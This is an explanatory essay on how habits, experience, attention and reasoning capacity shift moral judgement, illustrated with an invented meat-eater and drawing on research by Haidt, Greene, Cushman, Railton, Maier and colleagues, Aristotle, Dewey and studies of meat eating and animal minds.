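# Moral vantage points: how changes in habits, experience and reasoning capacity could shift moral judgement

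## What a moral vantage point is and what can change in it

A moral judgement is a person's verdict that an act, practice or trait is right, wrong, permissible, good or bad. Moral philosophy consists largely of arguments for and against such verdicts. But a verdict also depends on the person's experiences and habits, what she notices, what moves or disgusts her, and how well she can follow a line of thought. If one of these changes, her verdict may change even though nobody has argued with her.

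Nora, an invented person, thinks that eating meat is permissible. She might change her mind in at least five ways. A friend might argue that pigs suffer much as dogs do and that she would never eat a dog. She might give up meat for a month to save money, and find that her old view no longer seemed obvious. Working on a pig farm might change her view. Her feelings about animals might change, perhaps after she got a dog, so that seeing a lorry full of pigs on the motorway now upset her. Or she might get better at noticing conflicts between her own opinions, and see without a friend's help that her views on dogs and pigs clash.

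### Changing the judge and arguing with her

Only the friend's argument is about whether eating meat is permissible, and the rest are changes in Nora. A *moral vantage point* is the standing condition from which someone judges. It consists of their experience, habits, patterns of attention and feeling, and capacity to reason. A *route of change* is a kind of cause that alters the judgement by changing the vantage point.

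Attention belongs on that list because Nora could always see the lorry, but the dog changed whether she looked at it as a load of pigs or as traffic. In *Attunement and Reason*, the philosopher Wayne Wu argues that many claims about moral perception are really claims about moral attention. He uses "attunement" to mean an agent's readiness to attend to something.

The word "standing" excludes passing influences. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleague Wheatley hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust at either the word "take" or the word "often", then had them judge six mildly disgusting stories. Haidt (2001) reports in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* that participants condemned the characters more harshly when a story contained their own trigger word. The participants were easy to hypnotise, so the result gives little idea of how large such effects are in general. The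 suggestion changed their judgements without changing their vantage points, except perhaps while it lasted.

An argument also differs from a route of change because it has a conclusion, so anyone can tell beforehand which way it is meant to shift someone's judgement. A job on a pig farm has no such intended direction. It might horrify Nora, or it might harden her until the slaughter lorry seems routine.

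Still, the line between the two is blurry. Nora would learn facts about pigs on the farm, and facts can serve as premises. One rough test is whether a letter describing what moved her would also move a friend who had stayed at home. If the friend believes every word but isn't moved at all, then working there changed Nora in a way that information alone could not. Getting better at spotting inconsistencies is an unusual case because it changes Nora but affects her judgement entirely through arguments, some of which she may have known for years.

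### Where moral judgements come from

Which of these changes would shift Nora's judgement depends on what produces it, and psychologists have disagreed about that for half a century.

In the 1970s and 1980s the leading figure was Lawrence Kohlberg, who thought that reasoning drives moral judgement. He gave people dilemmas and studied the reasons they gave for their answers. In the most famous one, a man named Heinz must decide whether to steal an overpriced drug to save his dying wife. Kohlberg found a progression of six stages, from children who think about what will happen to themselves up to people who reason from general principles. Children move up because they become better able to see a situation from someone else's side. In his 1971 talk *Indoctrination versus Relativity in Value Education*, Kohlberg argued that people's basic values differ largely because they are at different levels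 of maturity, and that contact with more mature thinkers helps them develop.

If Kohlberg was right, practice in reasoning and in taking other points of view would shift Nora's vantage point, and her feelings about pigs would be material for that reasoning. Her verdict would still be hard to predict, because his levels classify the structure of a person's reasons, and he thought that people with the same basic values often make different decisions. Nora could have better reasons after moving up a level and still eat bacon.

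Kohlberg's own son refused to eat meat at age four because he thought it was bad to kill animals. Both parents tried to change his mind by explaining the difference between justified and unjustified killing, but he held out for six months. Kohlberg told the story to show that children do not simply copy their parents' values. A critic could equally use it to show that a good argument does little against a strong feeling. Kohlberg's successors Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) later narrowed the theory in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*. They replaced the stages with looser "schemas" and judged Kohlbergian theories most useful for questions about the formal structure of society, which are quite different from one woman's decision about what to eat.

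Haidt reversed this order in his *social intuitionist model*, in which a moral judgement usually starts as an intuition that comes to mind quickly and feels good or bad from the outset, without the person being aware of any steps behind it. On his account, people mostly come up with reasons later, when somebody asks for them, and use them to defend the judgement they have already made, as a lawyer defends a client. His best-known example is a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, with two kinds of contraception and no regrets. Most people condemn it immediately. They mention birth defects, remember the contraception, try another reason, find that it fails too, and still say the act is wrong. In an earlier study of Americans and Brazilians with Koller and Dias, Haidt had asked about acts that offend without harming anyone, such as eating one's own dead pet dog.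 How much the act would bother people predicted their verdicts better than whether they thought it did any harm.

On this model, the friend's argument about dogs can still change Nora's judgement if the word "dog" triggers a new intuition in her, though this isn't how the friend expects it to work. Haidt also allows that she might overturn her intuition by logic alone, which he thinks is rare and happens mainly when the intuition is weak and the person has mental capacity to spare. Or she might imagine herself in another's place and have a second feeling that conflicts with the first. Haidt adds a cause missing from the list of five, which is that her friends may stop eating meat. People's private judgements shift towards those of people they like, even when no one offers reasons.

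Habits can also shape a moral vantage point, but Haidt thinks that people acquire their intuitions mostly in childhood and adolescence, by taking part in the practices around them. He relies partly on a study by Minoura of Japanese children whose fathers' work took them to California for a few years. Those who were there between about nine and fifteen came to feel about friendship the way Americans do, while older arrivals could recite the American rules but never came to feel the same way. One study of friendship norms is weak evidence for a claim about moral feeling in general. If the claim holds, a month without meat at forty should do little to change Nora's moral intuitions.

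Haidt offered the model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact. Lacewing reviews the dispute in *Expert moral intuition and its development* and finds that both camps cite the studies that suit them, and that many of the experiments are too contrived to show how often people revise a first reaction in ordinary life. He quotes Haidt and a co-author conceding that the evidence cannot yet settle the precise roles of intuition and reasoning. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science*, most moral psychologists now hold some hybrid view, in which people make many everyday judgements instantly but can still reason their way to new ones when a case is hard or someone challenges them.

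Joshua Greene's *dual-process model* is a hybrid that links each process to its own type of verdict. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, Greene (2013) compares the moral brain to a camera with automatic settings, which are efficient but inflexible, and a manual mode, which is slow but flexible. The standard illustration is a runaway trolley that will kill five people. Most people would switch it to a side track where it kills one person, but most would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it, though this would also kill one to save five. Greene argues that pushing triggers an automatic emotional response, which supports the rule against killing, while controlled thought favours cost-benefit reasoning, which means choosing by the expected good and bad results even where that breaks a moral rule.

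Greene has had to revise the model. In *Dual-process morality and the personal/impersonal distinction* (2009), he accepted that critics had overturned his reading of the early reaction-time data. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), he also agreed that there is a compelling case against the idea that such dilemmas set a fast process against a slow one. He still thinks that studies of patients with brain damage show two distinct processes in conflict.

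That leaves two things that could change in Nora, the alarm, which may go off when she kills a pig by hand but not when she sees bacon, and how far she relies on it. Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, cites experiments in which people's moral verdicts depended on how inclined they were, in general or at that moment, to go with their first response. He adds that a person can override her horror at pushing the man but cannot make it disappear. If so, better reasoning might change Nora's conclusions long before it changes her first response to a plate of ham.

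A last group of theorists think emotional intuitions can be better informed than the comparison to an alarm suggests. The philosopher Peter Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, draws on neuroscience to argue that the emotional system is "a flexible learning system", so intuitions can embody years of experience, as a chess master's sense of a good move does. In the case of the brother and sister, he argues that the pair took a serious risk with their relationship, and that people who condemn them may be picking up on that risk without being able to put it into words. Sauer (2014), in *Educated Intuitions*, builds a rationalist theory on the similar idea that moral judgements can be automatic and still be shaped by past reasoning.

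On this view, nearly everything on Nora's list could change her over time, and she could even set out to change herself. The psychologist Darcia Narvaez, whose work Lacewing sets against Haidt's, points out that people can seek out situations that will alter their intuitions, or take up mindfulness training or therapy. Haidt recommends the same things, and the two seem to agree about the facts but not about how to describe them. Narvaez counts these methods as a success for reason, while Haidt replies that nobody would need such indirect methods if reasoning had much direct influence.

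But a trained intuition can still be a bad one. Greene replies to Railton that good training requires a fair sample of the cases one will later have to judge, and feedback that matches the values one actually holds. The pig farm may provide neither. Nora sees only one farm, and her rewards there are a wage and the approval of workmates who like people who are quick and don't fuss. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, a reply to Railton in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, argues that philosophers too must give reasons to trust their intuitions, even when a sophisticated learning process produced them.

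Even if intuitions produce most moral verdicts, reasoning may still be necessary to keep a person's verdicts reasonably consistent over the years, as Saunders (2017) argues in *The Necessity of Moral Reasoning*. Similarly, an engine can run today without an oil change but will eventually need one. When Saunders puts the two trolley cases to his students, most feel that their answers at least appear to conflict. Many look for a difference that would justify both answers, and many others revise one of them. He acknowledges that this evidence is anecdotal, but it illustrates *consistency reasoning*, which is revising a judgement because it conflicts with one's judgement of a similar case. Nora would be reasoning in the same way about dogs and pigs.

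### Shift, improvement and progress

Suppose the farm does horrify Nora, and she comes to think that eating meat is wrong. A questionnaire before and after would show that her judgement changed, but not whether it improved. Deciding that requires a standard by which the later judgement is better than the earlier one. To claim *moral progress* is to say that a society's moral beliefs or practices have changed for the better over time.

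These claims are easy to confuse, and *Imaginative Thought* (Byrne, 2026) describes an experiment that is a good test of whether one is confusing them. Participants rated how acceptable certain acts were, such as an airline passenger demanding that the crew move a Muslim passenger away from him, and gave them about 5 to 10 on a scale from 0 to 100. They then completed the sentence "it would be morally acceptable if…" and rated the act again, given the circumstances they had imagined. The ratings rose to about 45 to 50, even when participants had only twenty seconds for the whole exercise. People who had only labelled the behaviour, for example as "racism", did not change their ratings.

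That shift is very large, but it is hard to see as an improvement, since nobody had learned anything about the passenger. Part of it may come from judging a different act, because wanting a threatening neighbour moved is not the same as objecting to someone for being Muslim.

Conversely, a shift with no good reasons behind it can still be an improvement. Sauer retells Norbert Elias's history of how Europeans came to find it revolting to share a bowl or blow their nose on the tablecloth. They gave up these habits as impolite long before anyone knew about germs, and people argued from hygiene only after their feelings had changed. The change was plainly good for health, though insight into health played no part in it. Tracing where a judgement came from therefore does not settle whether it is a good one.

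Progress complicates this further, because societies can change without anyone changing their mind. Older people die and younger ones grow up with other views. A country might also eat half as much meat because beans became cheap. Someone who thinks eating meat is wrong could call that progress in practice while admitting that no one's moral judgement had improved.

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. For a realist, Nora's later verdict is better than her earlier one if it is closer to the truth about eating meat, or at least if she has become more reliable at finding such truths. Psychology can help by showing where moral judgement is unreliable.

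Other philosophers tie value to a person's own attitudes, so that what is right for Nora to do ultimately depends on what she cares about. Her verdict then improves when it better fits her attitudes, usually the ones she would have if she knew the facts and had resolved her contradictions. Ideal observer theories start from this idea. But the farm changed what Nora cares about. Eating the bacon fits her attitudes in March but not in September, so these philosophers have to specify which attitudes to judge her verdict by.

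Constructivists think that people build moral standards by procedures they could all accept as fair. In *Scepticism about Intuition*, Lenman (2015) recalls how John Rawls, the usual reference for this view, contrasted his "political constructivism" with rational intuitionism, the belief in moral truths that no procedure made. For a constructivist, Nora's judgement improves as it comes closer to what she could justify to other people under such a procedure, and her horror at the farm counts for little until she can turn it into reasons they might accept. The pigs take no part in the procedure, so somebody has to argue that their interests belong in it, and constructivists who agree on everything else can disagree about whether they do.

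## Learning from the consequences of past choices

People often see how their moral choices turn out. Nora falsely tells a friend that his fish stew is delicious, and a week later he serves it to his new boss. If she learns from that, she may judge white lies differently next time, even though nobody has argued with her about lying. Psychologists describe this kind of learning with tools from computer science, where programmers train a program by rewarding some of its actions and penalising others. These tools let psychologists specify exactly what a person might learn from a result and how broadly the lesson would apply.

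### What an act comes to be worth

*Model-free learning* attaches a value directly to an action based on its past results. *Model-based learning* builds a model of what leads to what and uses it to predict results. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food can show the difference. Experimenters let it eat until it loses interest in food, then put it straight back in the box with the lever. Under some conditions the rat starts pressing again, because pressing gained value when it produced food in the past, and that value contains no information about the food itself. Under other conditions the rat leaves the lever alone, as it would if it predicted food and did not want any.

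Cushman (2013), in *Action, Outcome, and Value*, argued that both kinds of learning are at work in the trolley cases. Most people have shoved somebody or seen it happen, and tears or a telling-off usually followed. Pushing a person therefore carries a stored negative value, which still applies on the footbridge even though this push would save four lives on balance, while flipping a switch has no such history. Model-based learning favours the sacrifice in both cases because it predicts one death instead of five, so the two kinds of learning conflict only over the push. The same idea would explain why people usually think it worse to poison a man than to withhold the antidote, since stored values attach mainly to things people do and doing nothing has hardly any history.

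Cushman and his colleagues tested part of this by asking people to commit pretend violence. Participants hit an experimenter's "leg" with a hammer, which they knew was a plastic pipe under his trousers, or fired a heavy fake gun at his face. Their blood vessels constricted, a sign of aversion, and did so more than when they watched someone else do it. If the thought of an injury had caused the reaction, watching should have caused it just as strongly. In a later study, people who said they would hate to stab a fellow actor with a stage knife were also more likely to reject killing one person to save five, even when two years separated the two questionnaires. How much they said they would hate to see a footballer break his leg did little to predict their judgement about the killing.

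Few of these people had ever shot anybody, so Cushman's account requires that people can also acquire stored values by watching others and being told things. He cites some evidence that they can. He also accepts that his account covers only some moral aversions. Horror at incest between siblings probably has an innate basis, and people learn many rules, such as not eating pork, because someone states them.

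Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, independently proposed much the same account and added a third influence, a fixed reflex to hold back when something bad seems likely. In her view, a person's choice depends on the sum of all three. Further experience can retrain the stored values, and so can imagining what would happen. If she is right, Nora's feeling about an act could fade or grow depending on what has followed from acts of that kind. The change might be slow. Greene describes rats that had long been in the habit of eating a certain food and needed several bouts of nausea to give it up after experimenters spiked it, while rats with less training stopped sooner.

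Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, objected that people learn to dislike many actions they don't consider wrong. Someone who has burnt a hand on a stove avoids touching stoves without thinking it immoral, so a moral judgement must require more than a history of bad outcomes. She also found very little evidence for the account's main predictions. One is that people with different histories of reward and punishment will judge differently, other things being equal. Another, suggested by Cushman himself, is that pushing a man off the bridge with one's hands should seem worse than doing it with one's backside, because people have less experience of pushing with their backsides.

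### Can a trained intuition be tracking something real?

Peter Railton objects that this account underrates the intelligence of intuition. In an earlier paper he imagined a defence lawyer who has the stronger evidence but senses that she is losing the jury. She drops her usual detached manner, speaks from the heart and wins. She couldn't have said beforehand what was wrong, but years in court have taught her to notice it.

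Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, accepts that stored values exist. He flips the light switch at the top of his cellar stairs even when he is going down to replace the dead bulb, but he would lose the habit if the light stayed broken for several weeks. Philosophers have been thinking about the footbridge case for decades, and pushing the man still seems worse to them than flipping a switch to divert the trolley. Railton thinks that if this were due only to a stored value, the value should have weakened by now. This argument is more of a problem for Crockett, who thinks imagined results can retrain a value, than for someone who thinks only real results can, because philosophers have only imagined pushing the man.

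Railton also tried a new case on his ethics students. A suicide bomber is running at the closing doors of a crowded bus, and you can stop him only by pushing a large man, who is getting off, into his path. Both men will die, and five passengers will live. Of 42 students, 70% said to push. A stored aversion to pushing people should have discouraged this answer as much as it does in the footbridge case. Railton infers that the students' intuitions came from an unconscious model of the whole situation, including who is threatening whom and what people in that situation are like. He admits that a classroom poll is not a proper experiment, and that the bus and footbridge cases differ in too many ways to compare cleanly. The result still counts against the idea that the push alone determines people's judgement.

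Greene and Railton disagree less than they seem to. Greene once suspected that the horror at pushing someone came from an innate response, but he now thinks it comes mainly from learning. Railton shares Greene's worry that people may not learn from fair samples, since everyone grows up in one family and one place. The lawyer's intuition deserves some trust because courtrooms are fairly regular and she hears a verdict after every trial, but much of moral life lacks that regularity and feedback.

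### From acts to strategies

The simplest version of model-free learning takes one line:

Q(new) = Q(old) + learning rate × (moral evaluation of the outcome − Q(old))

Q is the value the learner currently attaches to an action. The part in brackets is the *prediction error*, the gap between how good the result was and how good she expected it to be. The learning rate, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of that gap she closes each time. In Cushman's example, an action with a value of 1.3 brings a reward of 2.0, and its value rises to 1.5. The learner needn't remember earlier results, because the current value summarizes them.

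Suppose Nora rates outcomes from −1 (extremely bad) to +1 (extremely good), has a learning rate of 0.5 and starts from a value of 0. The table shows the learning rule applied to the same four ratings in two different lives. In the first, she tells four white lies, while in the second she breaks a rule in four different ways, each time because she has weighed up the results and expects more good than harm.

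| Choice | First life | Second life | Her rating of the outcome | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lies about a stew | Lies about a stew | −0.6 | 0 + 0.5 × (−0.6 − 0) = −0.3 |
| 2 | Lies about a haircut | Breaks a promise to her aunt to help three friends move house | −0.7 | −0.3 + 0.5 × (−0.7 + 0.3) = −0.5 |
| 3 | Lies about a novel | Reads her brother's messages because she fears he is in trouble | +0.1 | −0.5 + 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.5) = −0.2 |
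| 4 | Lies about a singing voice | Skips the farm's quarantine to get a sick pig to the vet | −0.8 | −0.2 + 0.5 × (−0.8 + 0.2) = −0.5 |

In the first life, the last column shows the value of telling white lies. Nora will be wary of telling a fifth, but she has learned nothing about promises or quarantine.

In the second life, the last column is the value of cost-benefit reasoning, and she gets these numbers only if she credits or blames the reasoning for each result. If she credits or blames the act instead, she ends up with four separate values, each changed once: −0.3 for lying, −0.35 for breaking promises, +0.05 for reading someone's messages and −0.4 for skipping quarantine. If she is then asked whether the police should buy stolen bank records to catch tax evaders, none of these four values applies. She would need the value of −0.5 for cost-benefit reasoning, which applies because buying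 the records is another case of breaking a rule for the sake of the results.

Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, proposed that people do learn about strategies in this way, and called it *metacognitive moral learning*. In their model the values only shift the odds of using each strategy:

P(cost-benefit) = e^(τ × Q(cost-benefit)) / (e^(τ × Q(cost-benefit)) + e^(τ × Q(rules)))

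The number τ sets how strongly the values influence the person's choices. If τ is 2 and following rules still has a value of 0, Nora's chance of using cost-benefit reasoning falls from 50% to about 27% over the four choices.

Their model-based version counts good and bad results for each strategy and uses a beta distribution to represent the person's belief about how often the strategy works. If Nora begins as though she had already seen one good and one bad result, her one success and three failures give Beta(2, 4), an expected success rate of one in three. How bad each failure was makes no difference. Each new result counts for less as the total grows, whereas a fixed learning rate always gives most weight to the latest one.

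The line between acts and strategies is not sharp. Cushman had already allowed that values can attach to mental acts, such as bringing a rule to mind, and to broad descriptions of acts, such as "harm a person". How broadly a learner generalizes a lesson depends on how she describes to herself what she did.

### Thirteen dilemmas with endings

Maier and colleagues tested the idea in four online experiments with 2,328 participants, nearly all in Britain. Each person worked through 13 dilemmas based loosely on real events. For each one, they rated how right an action would be, decided whether to do it, read what happened next and rated how good or bad that was. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two conditions. In one, cost-benefit choices always ended well and rule-following choices always ended badly; in the other, the reverse happened.

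One dilemma takes place on a sinking ferry in 1987. A man has frozen on a rope ladder, and the people below him will drown unless someone pushes him off. He dies whatever the choice, but in the cost-benefit world pushing him saves everyone else, and leaving him there drowns them all. In the rule world, he drags the ladder down with him if pushed, and everyone drowns. If left alone, he soon falls off, and the others climb to safety. In other dilemmas, the rule favoured acting, such as quitting a job at a laboratory that tests on animals, so nobody could do well by always answering yes or always answering no.

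In Experiment 1, the share of cost-benefit choices rose from 51.8% on the first dilemma to 68.2% on the last in the cost-benefit world, and fell from 55.7% to 44.3% in the rule world. Each figure has a margin of about ±7 percentage points. The two groups started almost level and were 24 points apart after thirteen short stories.

The participants then filled in a scale on whether it is acceptable to harm some people for the greater good, which psychologists usually treat as measuring a stable trait. The group from the cost-benefit world scored higher by 0.56 standard deviations in Experiment 1, 0.42 in Experiment 2 and 0.52 in Experiment 3. A second scale, measuring belief in fixed moral rules, showed much smaller differences of 0.17 and 0.20 in the two experiments that compared whole groups on it.

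The effect on donations was smaller. In Experiment 2, participants divided £200 between two medical charities, knowing that the researchers would carry out one randomly chosen person's decision. One charity promotes trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers to develop vaccines faster. It received an average of £97.70 from people in the cost-benefit world and £86.73 from people in the rule world, a difference of 0.17 standard deviations that was only just statistically significant. Experiment 3, which had more than twice as many participants and three donation decisions, showed no clear difference between the groups as a whole. There was a difference of about £22 per donation among people whose earlier choices gave strong evidence that they had been learning about strategies.

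Participants might have guessed what the researchers wanted, so for Experiment 4 Maier and colleagues split the work into what looked like two unrelated studies, run by different researchers at universities in Los Angeles and London. The second study came an average of two hours after the first. Only about 2% of participants thought they had met any of the experimenters before, and the team excluded them. Among the remaining 727, strategy learners from the two worlds again differed on both attitude scales, and their donations to the cost-benefit charities differed by about £21.

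That makes guessing an unlikely explanation. But the researchers had decided beforehand to test the carry-over only in strategy learners, whom they identified from choices made after random assignment. People already inclined to weigh costs and benefits may have looked like quick learners in the condition that rewarded doing so, and people attached to rules may have looked like quick learners in the other condition. Part of the gap between the two sets of learners could therefore have existed before the experiment. The whole-group comparisons in the first three experiments avoid this problem, and they give good support for a shift in attitudes and weak support for a shift in donations.

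### What the participants had learned

Maier and colleagues also looked for signs of each kind of learning. After the main task in Experiment 2, participants predicted how new dilemmas would turn out, and people from each world expected better results from the strategy that had worked there. They also imagined firing a fake gun at someone in a play, and how bad they felt did not depend on which world they had come from. Different histories did lead to different choices, which partly answers Ayars's complaint. But the stored aversion in Cushman's account did not measurably change, perhaps because thirteen stories are few compared with a lifetime of learning not to point guns at people.

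Many participants seem to have changed their minds about what tends to happen when people break rules for the greater good. That is a belief about facts, which Nora could put in a letter to her friend at home. Participants applied it surprisingly widely. A made-up ending to a ferry disaster is poor evidence about vaccine trials, yet 67% of participants said they had learned something about the real world from the task, and people who took it more seriously learned more about strategies.

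Moral judgements themselves changed least. In Experiment 1, ratings of how right an action was shifted with experience in the cost-benefit world, but in the rule world the shift narrowly missed significance. In Experiment 2, neither group showed a clear shift. When Maier and colleagues pooled the studies, they found an overall effect on judgements, though it was weaker than the effect on choices. They suggest that some people took "How morally right is it?" to be about the act itself, regardless of its consequences. If so, a person can learn to do one thing while still thinking the other is right.

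People also learned different things in the two worlds. In the last three experiments, learning about strategies best explained the choices of between 86% and 93% of people in the cost-benefit world but only 28% to 42% in the rule world. Most of the others in the rule world seemed to have learned a cruder lesson about whether to act or hold back. This would have worked fairly well, because holding back was the successful choice in eight of the thirteen dilemmas there. Maier and colleagues think fewer people learned about strategies in the rule world because there are many rules but only one cost-benefit strategy. Someone who learns from the ferry dilemma that "do not kill" is a good rule has learned nothing about fraud. The researchers have not yet tested this explanation by keeping one rule the same throughout.

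Because at least 95% of participants showed some kind of learning, the researchers draw the bolder conclusion that at most 5% of people would stick to moral rules however badly this had turned out before. That is premature, because good endings appeared in green and bad ones in red, and a person who thinks killing is wrong whatever happens could still learn which answers turn green. In Experiment 1, only about 6% of participants mentioned the colours as part of how they decided, though people do not always know what has influenced them.

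### Late results, missing results and the learner's own standard

The experimenters chose the outcome of each decision, and that outcome always followed. Maier and colleagues say they did this because thirteen trials leave little room for a weaker signal. They add that in preliminary work people still seem to learn when the better strategy succeeds only 70% of the time. They do not know whether the effects last beyond a few hours. They suggest that the closest everyday equivalent is learning from stories. The lesson of *Robin Hood* is that breaking rules for the greater good works out, and the lesson of *Les Misérables*, as they read it, is the reverse. A story's author also chooses the outcome, which may not resemble what usually happens.

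In real life, the consequences of a choice often arrive late or fall on somebody else. Nora gets her wages from the pig farm every month, but the pigs die in another building, and if her shortcut with the quarantine makes animals ill on a farm down the road, she may never hear of it. Maier and colleagues are optimistic about situations with frequent, prompt and accurate feedback, but they accept that where people cannot see the consequences clearly, the reactions of others may shape their evaluations more.

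The update rule is also limited because Nora revises only the value of the strategy she used. If early bad luck puts her off cost-benefit reasoning, she will rarely try it again, so she is unlikely to find out that she was just unlucky.

Even perfect feedback about consequences would not determine how a person evaluates them. Suppose Nora and a workmate load the same four lorries of pigs. She rates each occasion −0.6, because the animals scream, and he rates it +0.4, because they finish early. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a starting value of 0, the job ends up with a value of about −0.56 for her and +0.38 for him. Their valuations have diverged even though they saw the same things, and loading more lorries will not bring them closer. Greene illustrates this with a rat whose favourite food contains a slow poison that it cannot detect. Every meal tastes good, so the rat's valuation of the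 food is reinforced each time it eats.

Maier and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments by using each participant's own ratings. Nearly everyone also agrees that it is better for a ferry's passengers to live, which helped. The researchers say the learning serves the greater good when people judge consequences impartially enough, but this leaves open where the impartiality comes from.

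Railton thinks much of it comes from empathy, which develops before anyone teaches a child moral rules. Babies under a year old prefer a puppet that helps another up a hill to one that gets in its way. In an experiment by Crockett and her colleagues, adults would generally pay more to spare a stranger an electric shock than to spare themselves. Railton also mentions children as young as about six who refuse meat in families that eat it and give animal suffering as their reason. A child like that already sees the screaming on the lorry as a bad result, while Nora's workmate has heard it for years without learning to see it that way.

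## How repeated practice changes what people judge wrong

Nora's workmate may well have minded the screaming in his first week on the farm. If he did, he may have stopped minding because he heard it every day at work, rather than because he learned something about pigs or the work went well. *Habituation* is the shaping of perception, feeling and judgement by repeated action. Under the value-update rule, an act gains or loses value according to how well it turns out, but habituation can change what a person counts as turning out well.

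### Becoming just by doing just acts

Aristotle compares virtues to crafts in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. People become builders by building and lyre-players by playing the lyre, and in the same way they become just by doing just acts and brave by doing brave ones. People are born with only the capacity to acquire a virtue. Throwing a stone into the air ten thousand times won't train it to rise, but practice can make a person just or unjust.

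Practice changes what people feel as well as what they do. Someone who repeatedly stands her ground in danger gets used to feeling confident. Aristotle therefore takes the pleasure or pain that accompanies an act as a sign of the person's character. A man who turns down a third helping but resents it is not yet temperate, because a temperate man would turn it down happily. By this test, Nora is abstaining in the first week of her month without meat but is not yet temperate.

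It seems that a person would already have to be just in order to do just acts. Aristotle replies that a child can write a grammatical sentence by luck, or because someone told her what to write, but she knows grammar only when she writes it from her own knowledge. Likewise, a person acts justly in the full sense only if she knows what she is doing, chooses the act for its own sake and acts from a settled character. Nora, who gave up meat to save money, is doing what someone who cares about pigs would do, but for a different reason, and it is unclear whether a month of this could make her care.

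Aristotle also thinks that habits determine who can benefit from moral argument. Ethical arguments start from judgements that a well-brought-up person already accepts, even before knowing why they are true. He says young people make poor students of ethics because they lack experience of life and follow their passions, and that older people can be immature in the same way. If he is right, the friend's argument about dogs and pigs persuades Nora only because she already sees that hurting a dog is bad. Someone brought up to kick dogs could understand every step of the argument and still feel no need to spare the pigs.

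The American philosopher John Dewey gave habits an even larger role. He held that people filter all their experience through them, as Mudde, Schuhmann and Jacobs (2025) explain in *Engaging in moral learning*. His example was posture. A man who slouches and tries to stand up straight will usually stand badly in a different way, and he will take the unfamiliar feeling as proof that he is now straight, because years of slouching have shaped his sense of what straight feels like. If moral habits are similar, Nora's workmate cannot check his opinion of the lorry by looking at it again.

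Dewey thought that people change their habits when they meet a situation those habits don't fit. They then try other ways of acting and seeing, which become habits only if other people respond to them. Nora's month might start this process in a small way. She has to find something else to cook, and at her mother's on Sunday she has to explain why she isn't having the lamb.

### Intuition as a practised skill

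The psychologists Narvaez and Lapsley (2005) reach a similar view from research on expertise. In *The Psychological Foundations of Everyday Morality and Moral Expertise*, they compare much of everyday moral judgement to a skill such as driving, which practice makes automatic. People use some moral concepts so often that these come to mind unprompted, and they follow well-practised routines in dealing with others. Narvaez and Lapsley cite a study by Colby and Damon of people with extraordinary moral commitments, who rarely described agonising over what to do and mostly "just knew".

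Sauer calls the results of such training "educated intuitions". He thinks this education can happen both before and after a judgement. For example, Nora practises for a month and then reacts to ham differently. Or she reacts first, her brother asks why, and her answer sounds so feeble that she reacts a little differently the next time.

Practice can also make people certain of their judgements. Narvaez and Lapsley report that the psychologist John Bargh suggested people feel sure of their social judgements because these take no effort, so they trust interpretations they never noticed making. Nobody had yet explored how far this holds for moral convictions, but if it does, certainty is a poor guide to whether a habit is good. The workmate would feel as sure that the noise is nothing to worry about as Nora feels that it is dreadful.

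### How an act could change a verdict

Psychologists have proposed several ways that doing something might change a person's opinion of it. The best known is *cognitive dissonance*, which Leon Festinger described in the 1950s. A person who acts against her beliefs feels uncomfortable, and she can relieve the discomfort by changing either her behaviour or her beliefs. If the act is already done, the belief is easier to change. In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and Carlsmith had students do an hour of very dull tasks and then tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Students who were paid one dollar later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than students who were paid twenty. Festinger's explanation was that twenty dollars was a good enough reason to lie but one dollar was not, so the students paid one dollar came to believe that what they had said was mostly true.

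Daryl Bem replied that attitudes could change in this way without discomfort. He thought people often work out their own attitudes as an observer would, by looking at what they do. A student who praised the tasks for a dollar concludes that he must have quite liked them. Nora, turning down bacon for the third week running, might conclude that she must care about pigs. On Bem's account, she should be less likely to think so if she remembers that she was saving money.

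A third possibility is that repetition simply weakens a feeling, which may return after a break from the activity. This process involves neither discomfort nor inference. If the job seemed wrong to the workmate because the lorry horrified him, his judgement could fade along with the horror.

The dissonance explanation has lost some of its support. In 2024 Vaidis and colleagues published a test of it from 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants, some of whom wrote an essay against their own opinion. These participants' attitudes differed from those of people who wrote about something neutral. But dissonance theory also predicts a larger change in people who felt free to refuse the essay than in people who had little choice, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups. Acting against an opinion still seems able to change it, even if Festinger's explanation is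 wrong.

### Beef, nuts and the minds of cows

Meat is a convenient test case because most people eat it but also dislike cruelty to animals. In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010) tested whether eating meat lowers people's concern for animals. Participants ate either dried beef or dried nuts, then answered questions about animals. Those who ate the beef felt less obliged to show moral concern for animals in general and gave a cow lower moral status. Eating beef also indirectly made them less inclined to credit the cow with the mental states needed for suffering.

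Because the researchers decided who ate what, this design can show that something about the snack came before the judgement. It is less clear that eating it mattered, because beef also reminds people that cows are food. Bratanova (2011), working with two of the same researchers, found that people rated an animal as less able to suffer as soon as it was classified as food. The experiment also measured opinions only just after the snack, so it can't show whether the change lasts long enough to count as a change in vantage point.

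The large replication tested a study from a follow-up paper, *Don't mind meat* (2012), by Brock Bastian and colleagues. In the original study, 66 Australian students read about a cow and a lamb, one of which would move to another paddock to eat grass while the other would go to the abattoir. The students attributed less of a mind to the animal going to slaughter, by 0.40 standard deviations. Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated this with 959 American meat-eaters and found a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. The average rating fell from 4.81 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. Tan, Bastian and Smillie (2024), in *Meating of the Minds*, used a similar procedure with 311 meat-eaters and found a difference of 0.15.

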